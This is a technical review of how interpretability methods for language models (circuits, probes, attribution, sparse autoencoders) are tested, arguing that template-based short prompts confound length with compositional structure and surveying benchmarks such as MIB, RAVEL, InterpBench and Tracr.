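# Evaluating interpretability methods on simple and compositional language inputs

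## What explanation methods claim and how they are usually tested

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks produce their outputs. For language models, researchers have developed many explanation methods, which take a model and some inputs and return an account of what produced the output. They have mostly tried these methods on short sentences generated from templates. Real inputs can run to many pages and are often compositional, meaning that the correct reading depends on how the parts combine as well as which parts occur. For example, "the guard saw the thief" and "the thief saw the guard" contain the same words but mean different things. A negation, or a pronoun that refers back three sentences, creates the same kind of dependence over a longer stretch of text. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful accounts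 of internal mechanisms come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. Researchers therefore need to test whether the methods and their explanations remain reliable in harder cases.

### From tokens to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector of numbers for each one. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. The vector at a given layer and token position is the model's activation there.

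Each layer does two things. Its attention heads move information between positions, from earlier tokens to later ones. Its multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the activation at each position separately. Both add their result to what was already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this (leaving out a rescaling step) as

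$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the activations after layer $\ell$. At the end the model turns the activation at the last position into one score per vocabulary item, a logit, and the logits into probabilities for the next token.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses the example prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary". The model predicts it from the activation at the final "to", but the word "to" carries no information about who went to the store, so attention has to bring that information over from earlier words. Because every component adds its output to a running sum, a researcher can ask how much one component contributed, or replace its contribution with a different one and let the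 rest of the computation proceed.

### Four families of methods

Attribution scores are the simplest kind of explanation. *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (Singh, Inala and colleagues, 2024) describes them as numbers that represent each input part's impact on the output, which a method may compute by perturbing the input or from gradients. In the example, one would expect a high score on "Mary", and perhaps a sizeable one on the second "John", which rules John out as the recipient. These scores indicate which words mattered, but not how the model used them. Barez and colleagues also question their reliability, because different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and some are insensitive to the model's parameters, even though a description of the model should depend on them.

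A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that predicts a property from a model's activations. One could collect the activations at the final "to" from a few thousand sentences like the example, label each with the name that occurs twice, train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the probe can decode the information, but not that the model uses it to choose "Mary". To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activation along the direction the probe found and check whether the output changes accordingly.

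Researchers who report a circuit make the stronger claim that a specific subset of the model's components and connections carries out the task. For the example sentence, Wang and colleagues named 26 attention heads in the small model GPT-2. Researchers test such claims by ablation, which removes a component's contribution, usually by replacing it with an average or with its value on another input. A circuit is sufficient if the model still gives the answer when one ablates everything else, and necessary if the model no longer gives the answer when one ablates the circuit. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in behaviour.

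The fourth family starts from the observation that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature has one readable meaning, such as "a name that has already occurred". An attribution graph then shows which features influenced each other and the output on one prompt. Circuit Tracer, a widely used tool for drawing such graphs, first replaces the model's MLPs with substitutes built from learned features and holds the attention patterns fixed. The graph therefore describes an approximation of the model and does not explain how the attention patterns were computed. This omission matters for the example sentence, because attention moves "Mary" to the last position. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention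 via Sparse Post-Training*, point out that dozens of attention components can lie behind a single edge in such a graph.

### The standard test and its attractions

Wang and colleagues set the pattern for much later work on circuits. They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects, using only single-token names so that the answer would also be one token. They scored the model by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over more than 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time. They then ablated everything outside their circuit and checked how much of the score remained.

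That last comparison measures faithfulness, which generally means how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. The formulas for it differ between families of methods and even within one family. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, complain that researchers often define faithfulness ad hoc and use the word for two different goals. The first is to find the components that help the model do the task, and the second is to find every component with an effect, including those that push towards the wrong answer. Omitting a head that pushes towards "John" makes a circuit look better by the first standard and worse by the second.

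Researchers usually take the held-out sentences from the same templates as the sentences they used to find the explanation. Mueller and colleagues are stricter than most, because their private test set for the name task contains names and objects that appear nowhere in the public data. This detects a method that relies on particular names, but not one that would fail if the sentence had a third clause.

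Even so, templates are useful because they give researchers control over the input. If only the names differ between two prompts, then only the names can explain a difference in the output. Templates also make it easy to write counterfactual inputs, which are changed versions of an input designed so that rival explanations predict different results. Many circuit methods can't run without them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) lists several algorithms that need a corrupted partner for every clean prompt. For the name task, researchers can create the partner by putting in three unrelated names ("When Anna and Paul went to the store, Kate gave a drink to"). The sentence keeps its grammar and length but no longer has a single right answer.

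The counterfactual partner of a ten-page contract is much less obvious. The choice matters because the counterfactual largely defines the task. *Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for circuits behind individual questions, reports that one way of corrupting a multiple-choice question produces circuits that consist mainly of edges that match answer labels. These circuits have little to do with recalling facts or relating the question to the options.

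The third attraction is that token positions align. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) use a set of prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where every prompt has the same number of tokens and each position plays the same role. This lets researchers average scores position by position. Replacing "war" with "Black Plague" would shift every later token. Even Wang and colleagues had to average within one template at a time, because a position's grammatical role changes between templates.

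Automatic methods commonly avoid the problem by summing a component's scores over all positions, and Haklay and colleagues measured the effect of doing this. On the name task in GPT-2 small, positive and negative scores at different positions partly cancel. When they ranked connections with and without this cancellation, 17.1 percent of the top one percent differed, compared with 3.9 percent when they kept the ranking method fixed and changed the sample of sentences. They propose a schema that labels stretches of text by role, so that "war" and "Black Plague" are both labelled as the subject. Inputs then no longer need to be the same length. The schema still requires all inputs to have the same roles in the same order, so it can handle a longer noun phrase but not, in its current form, an extra clause that only some of the inputs contain.

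### What the models read in late 2026

The example prompt is 13 words long. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to models from dozens of developers, reports in its usage study *State of AI 2026* (2026) that the average request from an automated agent in October 2026 was 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for requests from accounts that behave like human users. In November, the agentic accounts sent 21 percent of requests but 79 percent of all tokens. Much of the length is repetition. OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) describes how an agent resends its whole context at every step: standing instructions, tool definitions, the files it has read and the record of every earlier tool call.

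These figures come from one marketplace, and a longer input is not necessarily more compositional. Many of the 86,200 tokens may not affect the next one. But even the human average is more than two hundred times as long as the sentence about Mary and John.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) observes that many studies of model internals look at a single next-token prediction, while real use involves generating many tokens. It argues that single-token settings are useful as controlled testbeds, but that their lessons may not carry over to real use. The mismatch is worse for agents, because their failures can build up over many steps and the responsible computation may be spread across all of them.

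### Transfer and re-application

The question "Does it work on complex inputs?" combines two questions that need separate experiments. Suppose someone has found a circuit on the example sentence and others like it. In a transfer test, they check whether that circuit, unchanged, still accounts for the model's answer on "When Mary and John, who had not spoken since the spring, went to the store, John gave a drink to". In a re-application test, they run the discovery method again on longer sentences like this one and check the new circuit there. People need the transfer test if they want to rely on a known mechanism, for instance by installing a probe as a monitor, and the re-application test if they want to use the discovery method on new material.

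*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tests whether a circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects transfers to six altered versions of a sentence template. The alterations include an added adjective, an opening phrase and a longer distracting phrase. On most of the altered versions the circuit scored between 81 and 88 percent, compared with 83 percent on the original. It failed to transfer when an adverb came just before the verb to be predicted. Copying activations from the other templates into the simplest one worked, but the reverse did not, so a test in only one direction could miss the failure. *Query Circuits* instead reruns circuit discovery on single questions from two standard question sets, ARC Challenge and MMLU.

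The two tests can appear to contradict each other. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five small models a copying task (after A B C D … A B C, predict D) and varied only how common the tokens were. They extracted 75 circuits. Circuits for rare tokens differed from those for common tokens and were systematically larger, which on its own would suggest that the models handle rare tokens with a separate mechanism. The transfer results suggested a shared mechanism instead. Connections found for only one frequency band also helped in the other bands, and in all but the smallest model, a core common to most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on the *same* band also gave different circuits, so the discovery algorithm seems to pick one of many subgraphs that work equally well. The study varied word frequency rather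 than composition, but the same caution applies to complex inputs, where a different-looking circuit is weak evidence that the model does something different.

### Three causes of a failure

When an explanation or a method does fail on complex inputs, there are three possible causes, and they call for different responses.

The model may compute differently on longer inputs. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement sentences in GPT-2 small and found that the circuits fell into two clearly separate groups according to sentence template. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports similar clustering for the name task. GPT-2's circuits cluster by the order in which the names appear, while Pythia's cluster more by surface wording. Both papers base their clusters on how much the circuits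 overlap. Overlap was misleading in the copying experiment, where the differences between bands were also systematic. The second paper's case is stronger because it also traces which signals the heads read. The decisive check is an interchange intervention, which copies an activation from the run on one input into the run on another and observes the output. If the computation does differ, the original explanation was right about short inputs but has a limited range, and the method is not at fault.

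The model may also be unable to do the task on some inputs, in which case it has no mechanism for getting them right. Mueller and colleagues argue that a model should generally perform well on a task, and on its counterfactual inputs, before anyone analyses how it does the task. In their measurements, GPT-2 small gets 92 percent on the name task but 6 percent on four-option questions about the colour of an object that the prompt has just described. Model size does not reliably predict accuracy, since Llama-3.1 8B is far larger but gets 71 percent on the name task. Evaluations therefore need a competence filter, which keeps only the inputs, or kinds of input, that the model reliably answers correctly. Without one, the faithfulness score may drop only because the model has started guessing.

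The remaining possibility is that the method misrepresents the model, as with the cancelling scores. Bayat Makou and colleagues found another example in how circuits are scored. Many evaluations keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, not just those the algorithm selected. In their experiments, this raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Such errors also occur on short prompts, where an inflated score can hide them.

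Competence is easy to measure, so it makes sense to rule out that cause first. The other two are harder to separate because the circuit would appear to change with the input in either case. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built a case where they knew the answer. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt under one cue and to answer from memory under another, and used ablation to confirm that the two rules relied on different groups of components in six of the models. They then ran their pipeline, which detected the difference. This gives some assurance that its negative result on word frequency was not just a failure to detect a difference. Nobody knows the answer in advance for an ordinary language model reading a long document.

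## Grading inputs by length and structure

A text can be more complex than the sentence about Mary and John in at least seven ways, and a method may work on some of them and fail on others. For each one, the table lists a measure and a pair of texts that differ mainly on that measure, with the second scoring higher.

| Dimension | What to count | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token length | Tokens in the input | The doctor called the nurse. | The anaesthesiologist called the physiotherapist. |
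| Items to track | People, objects or pairs the model must keep apart | Anna has the key and Paul has the map. | Anna has the key, Paul has the map and Ruth has the lamp. |
| Clauses and embedding | Clauses, and how many sit inside one another | The guard saw the thief and ran. | The guard saw the thief who ran. |
| Logical operators | Words such as "not", "or" and "every" | The key is in the drawer. | The key is not in the drawer. |
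| Position of the decisive words | Tokens between them and the answer | Anna has the map. Paul has the key. The key is with | Paul has the key. Anna has the map. The key is with |
| Irrelevant text | Tokens one could delete without changing the right answer | Paul has the key. The key is with | Paul has the key. It rained. The key is with |
| Reasoning steps | Facts the model must chain together | Paul has the key. The key is with | Paul has the box. The key is in the box. The key is with |

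Some of these pairs are better controlled than others. The two guard sentences have seven words each and differ in only one, but that word changes who runs. The third item, by contrast, has an additional clause and is four words longer.

### Confounds between the dimensions

The transfer test described earlier used a longer version of the name sentence, in which Mary and John "had not spoken since the spring". The insertion adds seven words, an embedded clause and a negation, and moves the first mention of both names seven words further from the answer. If a circuit scores worse on the longer sentence, any of these changes could be the reason.

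Length and structure also affect models separately. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on maths, question answering and coding. Performance fell by 13.9 to 85 percent as inputs grew, even when the models could retrieve everything relevant. It also fell similarly when the evidence came directly before the question, so distance from the evidence can't fully explain the drop.

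Structure also matters when length is held constant. *Imag-Eval* (2026) tests how well image generators follow written prompts. Its harder prompts tended to be longer, so the researchers compared about 100 prompts per difficulty level, all between 50 and 77 tokens long. In that subset, compositional load explained substantially more of the variation in performance than length did. The same problem arose in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), because a logical rule with several premises and quantifiers takes more words to write. Simpler and richer logics still differed in how much training they required when the researchers measured it against prompt length, and most of the runs overlapped in length anyway.

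Length and difficulty can also interact. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) ran 30 olympiad problems 50 times each, with and without a long stretch of extra input. The extra input lowered accuracy mostly on the medium and hard problems. Someone who pads only easy prompts could therefore wrongly conclude that length does not reduce accuracy.

These results all concern model accuracy or training cost, not explanation methods. But they show that longer input and harder structure can each make a model less accurate, so a test that varies either one needs a competence filter.

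An input's nominal grade may also overstate its complexity. *How to train your model organism* (2026) used models trained to answer yes or no by a hidden rule, and measured how well automated interpretability agents recovered the rule. The researchers graded the rules by the depth of the decision tree needed to express them. But for 10 of the 20 rules of depth two, and 2 of the 20 of depth three, a single input field was enough to predict the answer perfectly. More capable models at first appeared easier to interpret, but that correlation vanished once the researchers controlled for how well a single field could predict the rule's answers. It is therefore worth trying the simplest available shortcut on every grade of input before trusting the grade.

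### Matched filler and matched words

The usual way to isolate the effect of length is to add filler. *Same Task, More Tokens* (2024) kept each reasoning problem constant (in two of its tasks, two key paragraphs and a question) and embedded the key text in padding to reach target lengths between 250 and 3,000 tokens. It used two kinds of padding, one taken from books. Using two kinds helps because padding that resembles the task may distract the model as well as lengthen the input.

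Filler that adds only length is hard to write. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* varies its tasks separately by complexity, domain and syntax. One of its harder versions of the name task has three people, two of whom act together. Another adds a filler sentence, but that sentence contains an indirect object, so it probably gives the model something more to track. In a different task, the paper increases the number of entity-box pairs from two to eight while keeping the sentence form fixed. This separates the number of items from syntax but not from length, because every pair adds tokens. Padding the shorter lists to match the longest would remove the difference in length.

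One can isolate structure by keeping the words and changing how they combine, or by swapping a single function word, as in the guard sentences. An explanation that depends only on which words occur will be nearly the same for both versions. Token positions also stay aligned if the swapped words have the same number of tokens.

### The competence filter and its cost

Neither kind of matching helps if the model can't do the task, so the competence filter has to apply at every level of difficulty, not only to the simple inputs. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that people cannot reliably predict which combinations of concepts a model will fail on, even when it handles each concept alone. They estimated a direction in the model's activations for each concept. Models combined two concepts more reliably when the concepts' directions were nearly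 perpendicular than when they were close together. Two prompts with identical grades on all seven dimensions may therefore differ in whether the model can do them.

Researchers apply the filter to whole tasks or to single examples. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), a report on a competition built on MIB, considered only model-task pairs with at least 75 percent accuracy. In one part of MIB, Mueller and colleagues also drop every example that the model gets wrong in its original form or in any counterfactual version used. Checking the counterfactual versions matters because Qwen-2.5 0.5B answers all of the colour questions correctly when the options have the letters A to D, but only 52 percent when the letters are random.

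The result also depends on how one scores accuracy. On the name task, Llama-3.1 8B produces the right name as its next word 71 percent of the time, but ranks that name above the other one 100 percent of the time. It therefore passes a 75 percent threshold only by the second measure.

The filter removes the hard cases, which are often the reason for running the test. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built *RAVEL*, a benchmark of facts about cities, people and other entities, from the entities and templates on which Llama 2 7B was most accurate. They kept 800 of 3,552 cities and 90 of 150 city templates. Across all five kinds of entity, they kept 2,800 of 6,828 entities. The model may well have known some of the discarded cities, but its average accuracy on what was left was 94 to 97 percent, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how a method behaves where the model does poorly.

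Filtering each level separately creates another problem, because the hard levels keep only their easiest items and the levels no longer contain the same items. Keeping an item only if the model gets it right at every level makes the comparison fair but can discard many items. With nine conditions, 90 percent accuracy in each, and independent errors, only 39 percent of items would remain ($0.9^9 \approx 0.39$).

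### A grid of three lengths and three structures

The following grid combines these precautions. The task is to complete the last sentence with a name. Input length varies by row and structure by column, and the correct answer is in brackets.

| Length | Coordinated | Embedded | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 words | Anna thanked Paul, and then left. The person who then left was (Anna) | Anna thanked Paul, who then left. The person who then left was (Paul) | Anna thanked Paul, and then left. The person who never left was (Paul) |
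| 20 words | The hall was cold and the lights flickered. Anna thanked Paul, and then left. The person who then left was (Anna) | The hall was cold and the lights flickered. Anna thanked Paul, who then left. The person who then left was (Paul) | The hall was cold and the lights flickered. Anna thanked Paul, and then left. The person who never left was (Paul) |
| 28 words | Rain had fallen on the town since morning. The hall was cold and the lights flickered. Anna thanked Paul, and then left. The person who then left was (Anna) | Rain had fallen on the town since morning. The hall was cold and the lights flickered. Anna thanked Paul, who then left. The person who then left was (Paul) | Rain had fallen on the town since morning. The hall was cold and the lights flickered. Anna thanked Paul, and then left. The person who never left was (Paul) |

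A real test would use hundreds or thousands of tokens of filler and many names and verbs, and would check that word and token counts agree for the model. It would also swap the two names in half of the items, in case the model is biased toward "Anna".

Comparing cells down a column isolates the effect of adding irrelevant text. The filler comes first, so the decisive words stay the same distance from the answer if one counts token positions from the end. Moving the filler to just before the question would also increase that distance, and the difference between the two placements measures the effect of distance.

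Within a row, comparing "coordinated" with "embedded" isolates the relative clause, since only "and" changes to "who". Comparing "coordinated" with "negated" isolates the negation, since only "then" changes to "never". Comparing "embedded" with "negated" is less informative because the decisive words are of different kinds and "never" comes much closer to the end than "who".

The remaining comparison is whether structure costs more in long inputs than in short ones. If $s$ is the explanation's score in a cell, the interaction for embedding is

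$$(s_{\text{long, embedded}} - s_{\text{long, coordinated}}) - (s_{\text{short, embedded}} - s_{\text{short, coordinated}}).$$

Suppose a circuit scores 0.90 on short coordinated inputs, 0.80 on short embedded ones, 0.85 on long coordinated ones and 0.50 on long embedded ones. Embedding lowers the score by 0.10 in short inputs and by 0.35 in long ones, so the interaction is −0.25. A test that varied only one dimension at a time would have missed this interaction.

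The shortcut check reveals a flaw in the grid. A model that always names the first person gets the whole "coordinated" column right, and one that always names the second gets the other two columns right. Swapping the names doesn't help, but adding a fourth column that combines embedding and negation does. In "Anna thanked Paul, who then left. The person who never left was", the answer is again the first person, Anna. With this column, the answer comes first in half of the embedded and half of the non-embedded items, and likewise for negation. The average effects of embedding and negation then no longer depend on answer position, although one still can't tell an effect of answer position from an effect of combining the two structures.

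### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

MIB has two tracks, which mainly use four tasks: the name task, addition and subtraction of numbers of up to two digits, the colour questions, and grade-school science questions from ARC. The main models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, all much smaller than the leading models of late 2026. The prompts are short. The worked examples that Mueller and colleagues print have 7 words for arithmetic, 16 for names, 19 for colours and 24 for science, counting labels and option letters.

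In the circuit track, a method ranks the model's connections by importance. The tester keeps a share $k$ of them as the circuit $C_k$ and gives everything else the values it would have on a counterfactual input. The faithfulness of the circuit is

$$f(C_k) = \frac{m(C_k) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the difference in logits between the right answer to the original input and the right answer to the counterfactual one, $N$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. Two scores then summarise $f$ over all circuit sizes:

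$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards finding components that help the model do the task. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, penalises any departure from the full model's behaviour, and 0 is a perfect score.

The best method on average was a form of edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of replacing each connection's activation by averaging gradients over several steps between the original and the counterfactual input. In Llama its CMD was 0.01 on names, 0.00 on arithmetic, 0.14 on colours, 0.11 on the easy science questions and 0.22 on the harder ones, against about 0.74 for random circuits. The tasks differ in complexity, but also in format, subject matter and the number of examples available for finding the circuit (10,000 for names and 110 for colours), so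 it is unclear from the scores which difference explains the variation in CMD.

Arad and colleagues describe a competition that attracted eight new circuit methods. One team averaged the scores of three existing methods and one of its own, which raised CPR on the name task in GPT-2 to 2.43, from 2.30 for the best earlier method. Another entry, which discards connections with unstable effects, equalled the best CMD on the name task in GPT-2 and Qwen. On the colour questions, it did well in two models, but in Llama its CMD was worse than a plain baseline's (0.45 against 0.09). So a method that scores well on the name task may do poorly on others. None of the new methods has a published score on the harder science questions, where there was the most room for improvement.

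In the second track, a method has to find where the model stores a named variable from a proposed algorithm. In addition problems, one such variable is whether to carry a one. Copying it from the run on 30 + 47, which needs no carry, into the run on 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32. Distributed alignment search, which learns a subspace of the activations by training on such interventions, did best overall. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the model's raw neurons. For the carry variable, results in Gemma were at chance, and the best layer in Llama reached 65 percent. Mueller and colleagues note that the models may have no such variable for the methods to find.

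MIB includes colour questions with two to ten options, which would allow a test of item count, but the paper reports only the four-option version. The science questions have counterfactuals that move the answer or relabel the options, but none that change the meaning, because the questions share no token-level template.

### RAVEL and Generalized Associative Recall

RAVEL tests whether a method can find one attribute of an entity in the activations without disturbing the others. A typical prompt is "Paris is in the continent of". The tester replaces the supposed continent feature with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The model should then answer "Asia" but still say that people in Paris speak French. The Cause score is the share of cases where the targeted attribute changes, the Iso score is the share where the other attributes stay the same, and the final score is the average of the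 two.

Huang and colleagues tested every method on unseen entities and on unseen templates. A version of distributed alignment search trained on both goals scored 60.1 percent on new entities and 65.6 percent on new templates. Sparse autoencoders scored 48.6 and 46.8 percent, and swapping the whole activation scored about 40 percent. All the supervised methods had difficulty separating country from language, which may reflect how the model stores them. The new templates reword the same short query, and some put solved examples before it or imitate the style of a data file. Natural sentences from Wikipedia serve only as sources of replacement activations, and the model never answers questions about them.

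Generalized Associative Recall has the most compositional inputs. Ni, Xiao and colleagues built it in *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (2025) by combining three older interpretability tasks: looking up a pair in the prompt, recalling a fact, and the name task, which they treat as a kind of negation ("not Mary, therefore John"). For example, the prompt "John has an apple. Mary has a dog. So Mary has a kind of" should be completed with "animal". If the last sentence uses "doesn't have" instead of "has", the answer is "fruit". Each task takes two steps, and a step may involve simple matching or another relation, such as "is a kind of". Combining these options with changes of word order and a yes-or-no format gives 384 tasks.

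GPT-4 averaged 71.5 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell below 40 percent when both steps needed a relation other than matching and the statement was negated. Word order had much less effect. The ten models tested are now old, so the absolute figures are a poor guide to current systems.

Ni and colleagues then traced circuits by hand in Vicuna-33B, using eight tasks chosen partly because the model solves them well. They found some attention heads that respond to true statements and others that respond to false ones. Forcing the appropriate heads to act and disabling their opposites raised accuracy by 17, 14 and 6 percent in Vicuna models of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters. A small classifier given only four heads' activations reached 87 percent accuracy on natural sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset of logical inference, compared with 96.8 percent for the full model.

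The traced circuits also have the kind of confound described above. Different heads produce the answer in the affirmative and negated examples, but the two examples also ask for different relations. Ni and colleagues attribute the difference in heads to the relation, so it is not evidence that negation requires different answer-producing heads.

| Dimension | MIB | RAVEL | Generalized Associative Recall |
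|---|---|---|---|
| Token length | Short; varies by task | Short; some prompts add solved examples | A few short statements and one solved example |
| Items to track | Two names or four options | One queried entity | Three pairs by default |
| Clauses and embedding | Not controlled | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| Logical operators | Not controlled | Not controlled | Negation on or off |
| Position of the decisive words | Changed in some counterfactuals | Not controlled | Word order varied |
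| Irrelevant text | Wrong options | Not controlled | Distracting pairs |
| Reasoning steps | Not controlled | One recalled fact | Always two, with varying relations |

None of the three benchmarks varies depth of embedding or neutral filler while holding everything else constant. The closest they come to a matched comparison is between the affirmative and negated versions of a Generalized Associative Recall prompt, which share the same facts and differ by one added word.

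## Finding a correct explanation to compare against

Scoring an explanation requires a reference explanation, which is an independently known account of what the model computed or a stand-in for one. For the sentence about Mary and John, a researcher can guess which words matter, so a method that gives its highest scores to "store" and "the" is probably wrong. The guess is about the task rather than the model, but there are few alternatives in a 13-word sentence. Its words form 78 pairs that might interact, whereas the words of a 1,000-word report form almost 500,000. Several passages of the report may also support the same answer, and the model may have used any of them, or none if it answered from memory.

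There may also be more than one correct explanation, as the copying experiment suggested. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough for a researcher to list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and several interpretations of the same circuit. Conversely, when inputs vary, one explanation may combine two mechanisms without showing that they are separate. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, a single circuit found on a mixture of two tasks combined both mechanisms and was about as faithful as separate circuits for each task.

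### Models with a built-in circuit

The most certain reference comes from writing the mechanism first and then building a model that implements it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a program into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language with two kinds of instruction. Those that change the value at each position separately become MLPs, and those that select positions and average their values become attention heads. One example program computes the share of tokens so far that are "x". An MLP writes 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere, and an attention head then averages these numbers up to the current position. At the end of "xacx", the result is one half. Every variable has its own dimensions in the activations, so the researcher knows where each result is stored and which component computes it.

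Tracr can compile programs for compositional tasks, such as sorting numbers or checking nested brackets. But most of the compiled models' weights are zero, and no two variables share a dimension, whereas ordinary models seem to pack many features into shared dimensions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make the compiled models more realistic by compressing their activations. The compressed sorting model remained almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. It seemed to store each token's target position as a single number instead of one dimension per possible position, so the original program no longer described the model exactly. They recommend treating tests on compiled models as a minimum bar.

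Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, train the circuit in instead. Their 86 small transformers implement 85 Tracr circuits and a simplified circuit for the name task. During training, they apply the same interchange interventions to the known circuit $M^H$ and the new model $M^L$, and penalise two kinds of error:

$$L_{\text{match}}=\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\big(\mathrm{Int}(M^H,b,s,V^H),\,\mathrm{Int}(M^L,b,s,\Pi(V^H))\big)$$

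$$L_{\text{strict}}=\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\,\mathrm{Int}(M^L,b,s,V^L)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{Int}(M,b,s,V)$ is the output of $M$ on input $b$ when part $V$ takes its value from the run on input $s$. The first loss makes each circuit part $V^H$ and its assigned component $\Pi(V^H)$ have the same effect. The second keeps the output at the correct answer $y_b$ when the intervention changes a component $V^L$ outside the circuit. Without the second loss, the models also used components outside the circuit.

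The guarantee covers only inputs like those in training. Components outside the circuit may start to matter on other inputs, so one can't assume that the reference explanation still holds when an InterpBench model processes longer strings. Even on the usual inputs, some outside components had an effect when Gupta and colleagues set them to zero. They note that the circuits may not be entirely true, although researchers widely regard zero ablation as unreliable.

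The training procedure may also favour some methods. Gupta and colleagues found that ACDC, which intervenes on connections to see which ones matter, clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, which learns what to keep by gradient descent. An earlier comparison that included circuits found by hand had not shown a clear difference between the two. But gradients in Gupta and colleagues' models were very small, possibly because the models had been trained to perfection. Such small gradients would handicap some gradient-based methods for reasons unrelated to ordinary language models.

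Known circuits can also be used to check faithfulness scores. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) swapped some components of ten InterpBench circuits and four published ones to create alternatives of equal size. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by how closely it matched the full model's output probabilities, then compared this score with how often the circuit gave the full model's answer on new prompts. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score agreed with the model less often in 0.7 to 16.3 percent of pairs of alternatives on the InterpBench tasks. When they used zeros instead, the figure reached 70 percent on two tasks. On one of these, the score ranked the known circuit and an alternative wrongly in 72 percent of comparisons, and the higher-scoring circuit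 gave the model's answer 61 percentage points less often on average.

Some small reversals are unsurprising because a slight change in probabilities can flip an answer, but a 61-point gap is harder to explain this way. Geng and colleagues attribute such cases partly to the replacements, which give the remaining components unusual inputs. Restoring selected original signals corrected 96 of 100 persistent misrankings. Their agreement measure also relies on replaced activations and concerns behaviour, so it can't prove that the preferred circuit is the true mechanism either.

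### Artificial grammars

Researchers can also choose only the rule a network must learn and let training determine how the network implements it. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained small networks to distinguish well-formed strings from corrupted ones until the networks reached 100 percent accuracy on training and test data. They reasoned that a network with perfect accuracy must have learned the grammar, so a good interpretability method should find strong interactions between the symbols that the grammar links.

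In their simplest language, the first two symbols had to be identical and the rest were random. Another, called Dyck-2, consisted of two types of bracket that had to nest properly, in strings of up to 20 symbols and four levels. In "([])", for instance, the method should link the outer brackets to each other and the inner brackets to each other. The score was the average relative rank,

$$\mathrm{ARR}=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{(i,j)\in I}\frac{R(\Gamma_i)_j}{N-1},$$

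where $I$ is the set of linked pairs, $N$ the length of the string, and $R(\Gamma_i)_j$ the rank of symbol $j$ among the interactions of symbol $i$, counted upwards from 0. A perfect method scores 1 and a random one about 0.5.

The results depended heavily on what the method put in place of a removed symbol. On the identical-symbols language, four of five methods scored 1.00 with replacements from well-formed strings, while the fifth, Archipelago, scored 0.24. With replacements from corrupted strings, Archipelago rose to 1.00, while Integrated Hessians, a method based on second derivatives, fell from 1.00 to 0.31. On the brackets, replacing symbols with a vector of zeros gave scores between 0.47 and 0.68. Three methods scored at least 0.999 when the replacement was the same bracket in the other type, such as "[" for "(". English words have no obvious equivalent replacement.

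However, perfect accuracy is weaker evidence than it appears. Jumelet and Zuidema corrupted each Dyck-2 string by changing a single bracket, which always leaves unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets of some type. A network could therefore reach 100 percent by counting, without tracking nesting. The near-perfect scores suggest that their network did track nesting, but that argument relies on the methods being tested. Including corrupted strings such as "([)]", where the counts match but the nesting is wrong, would prevent a network from reaching 100 percent by counting alone.

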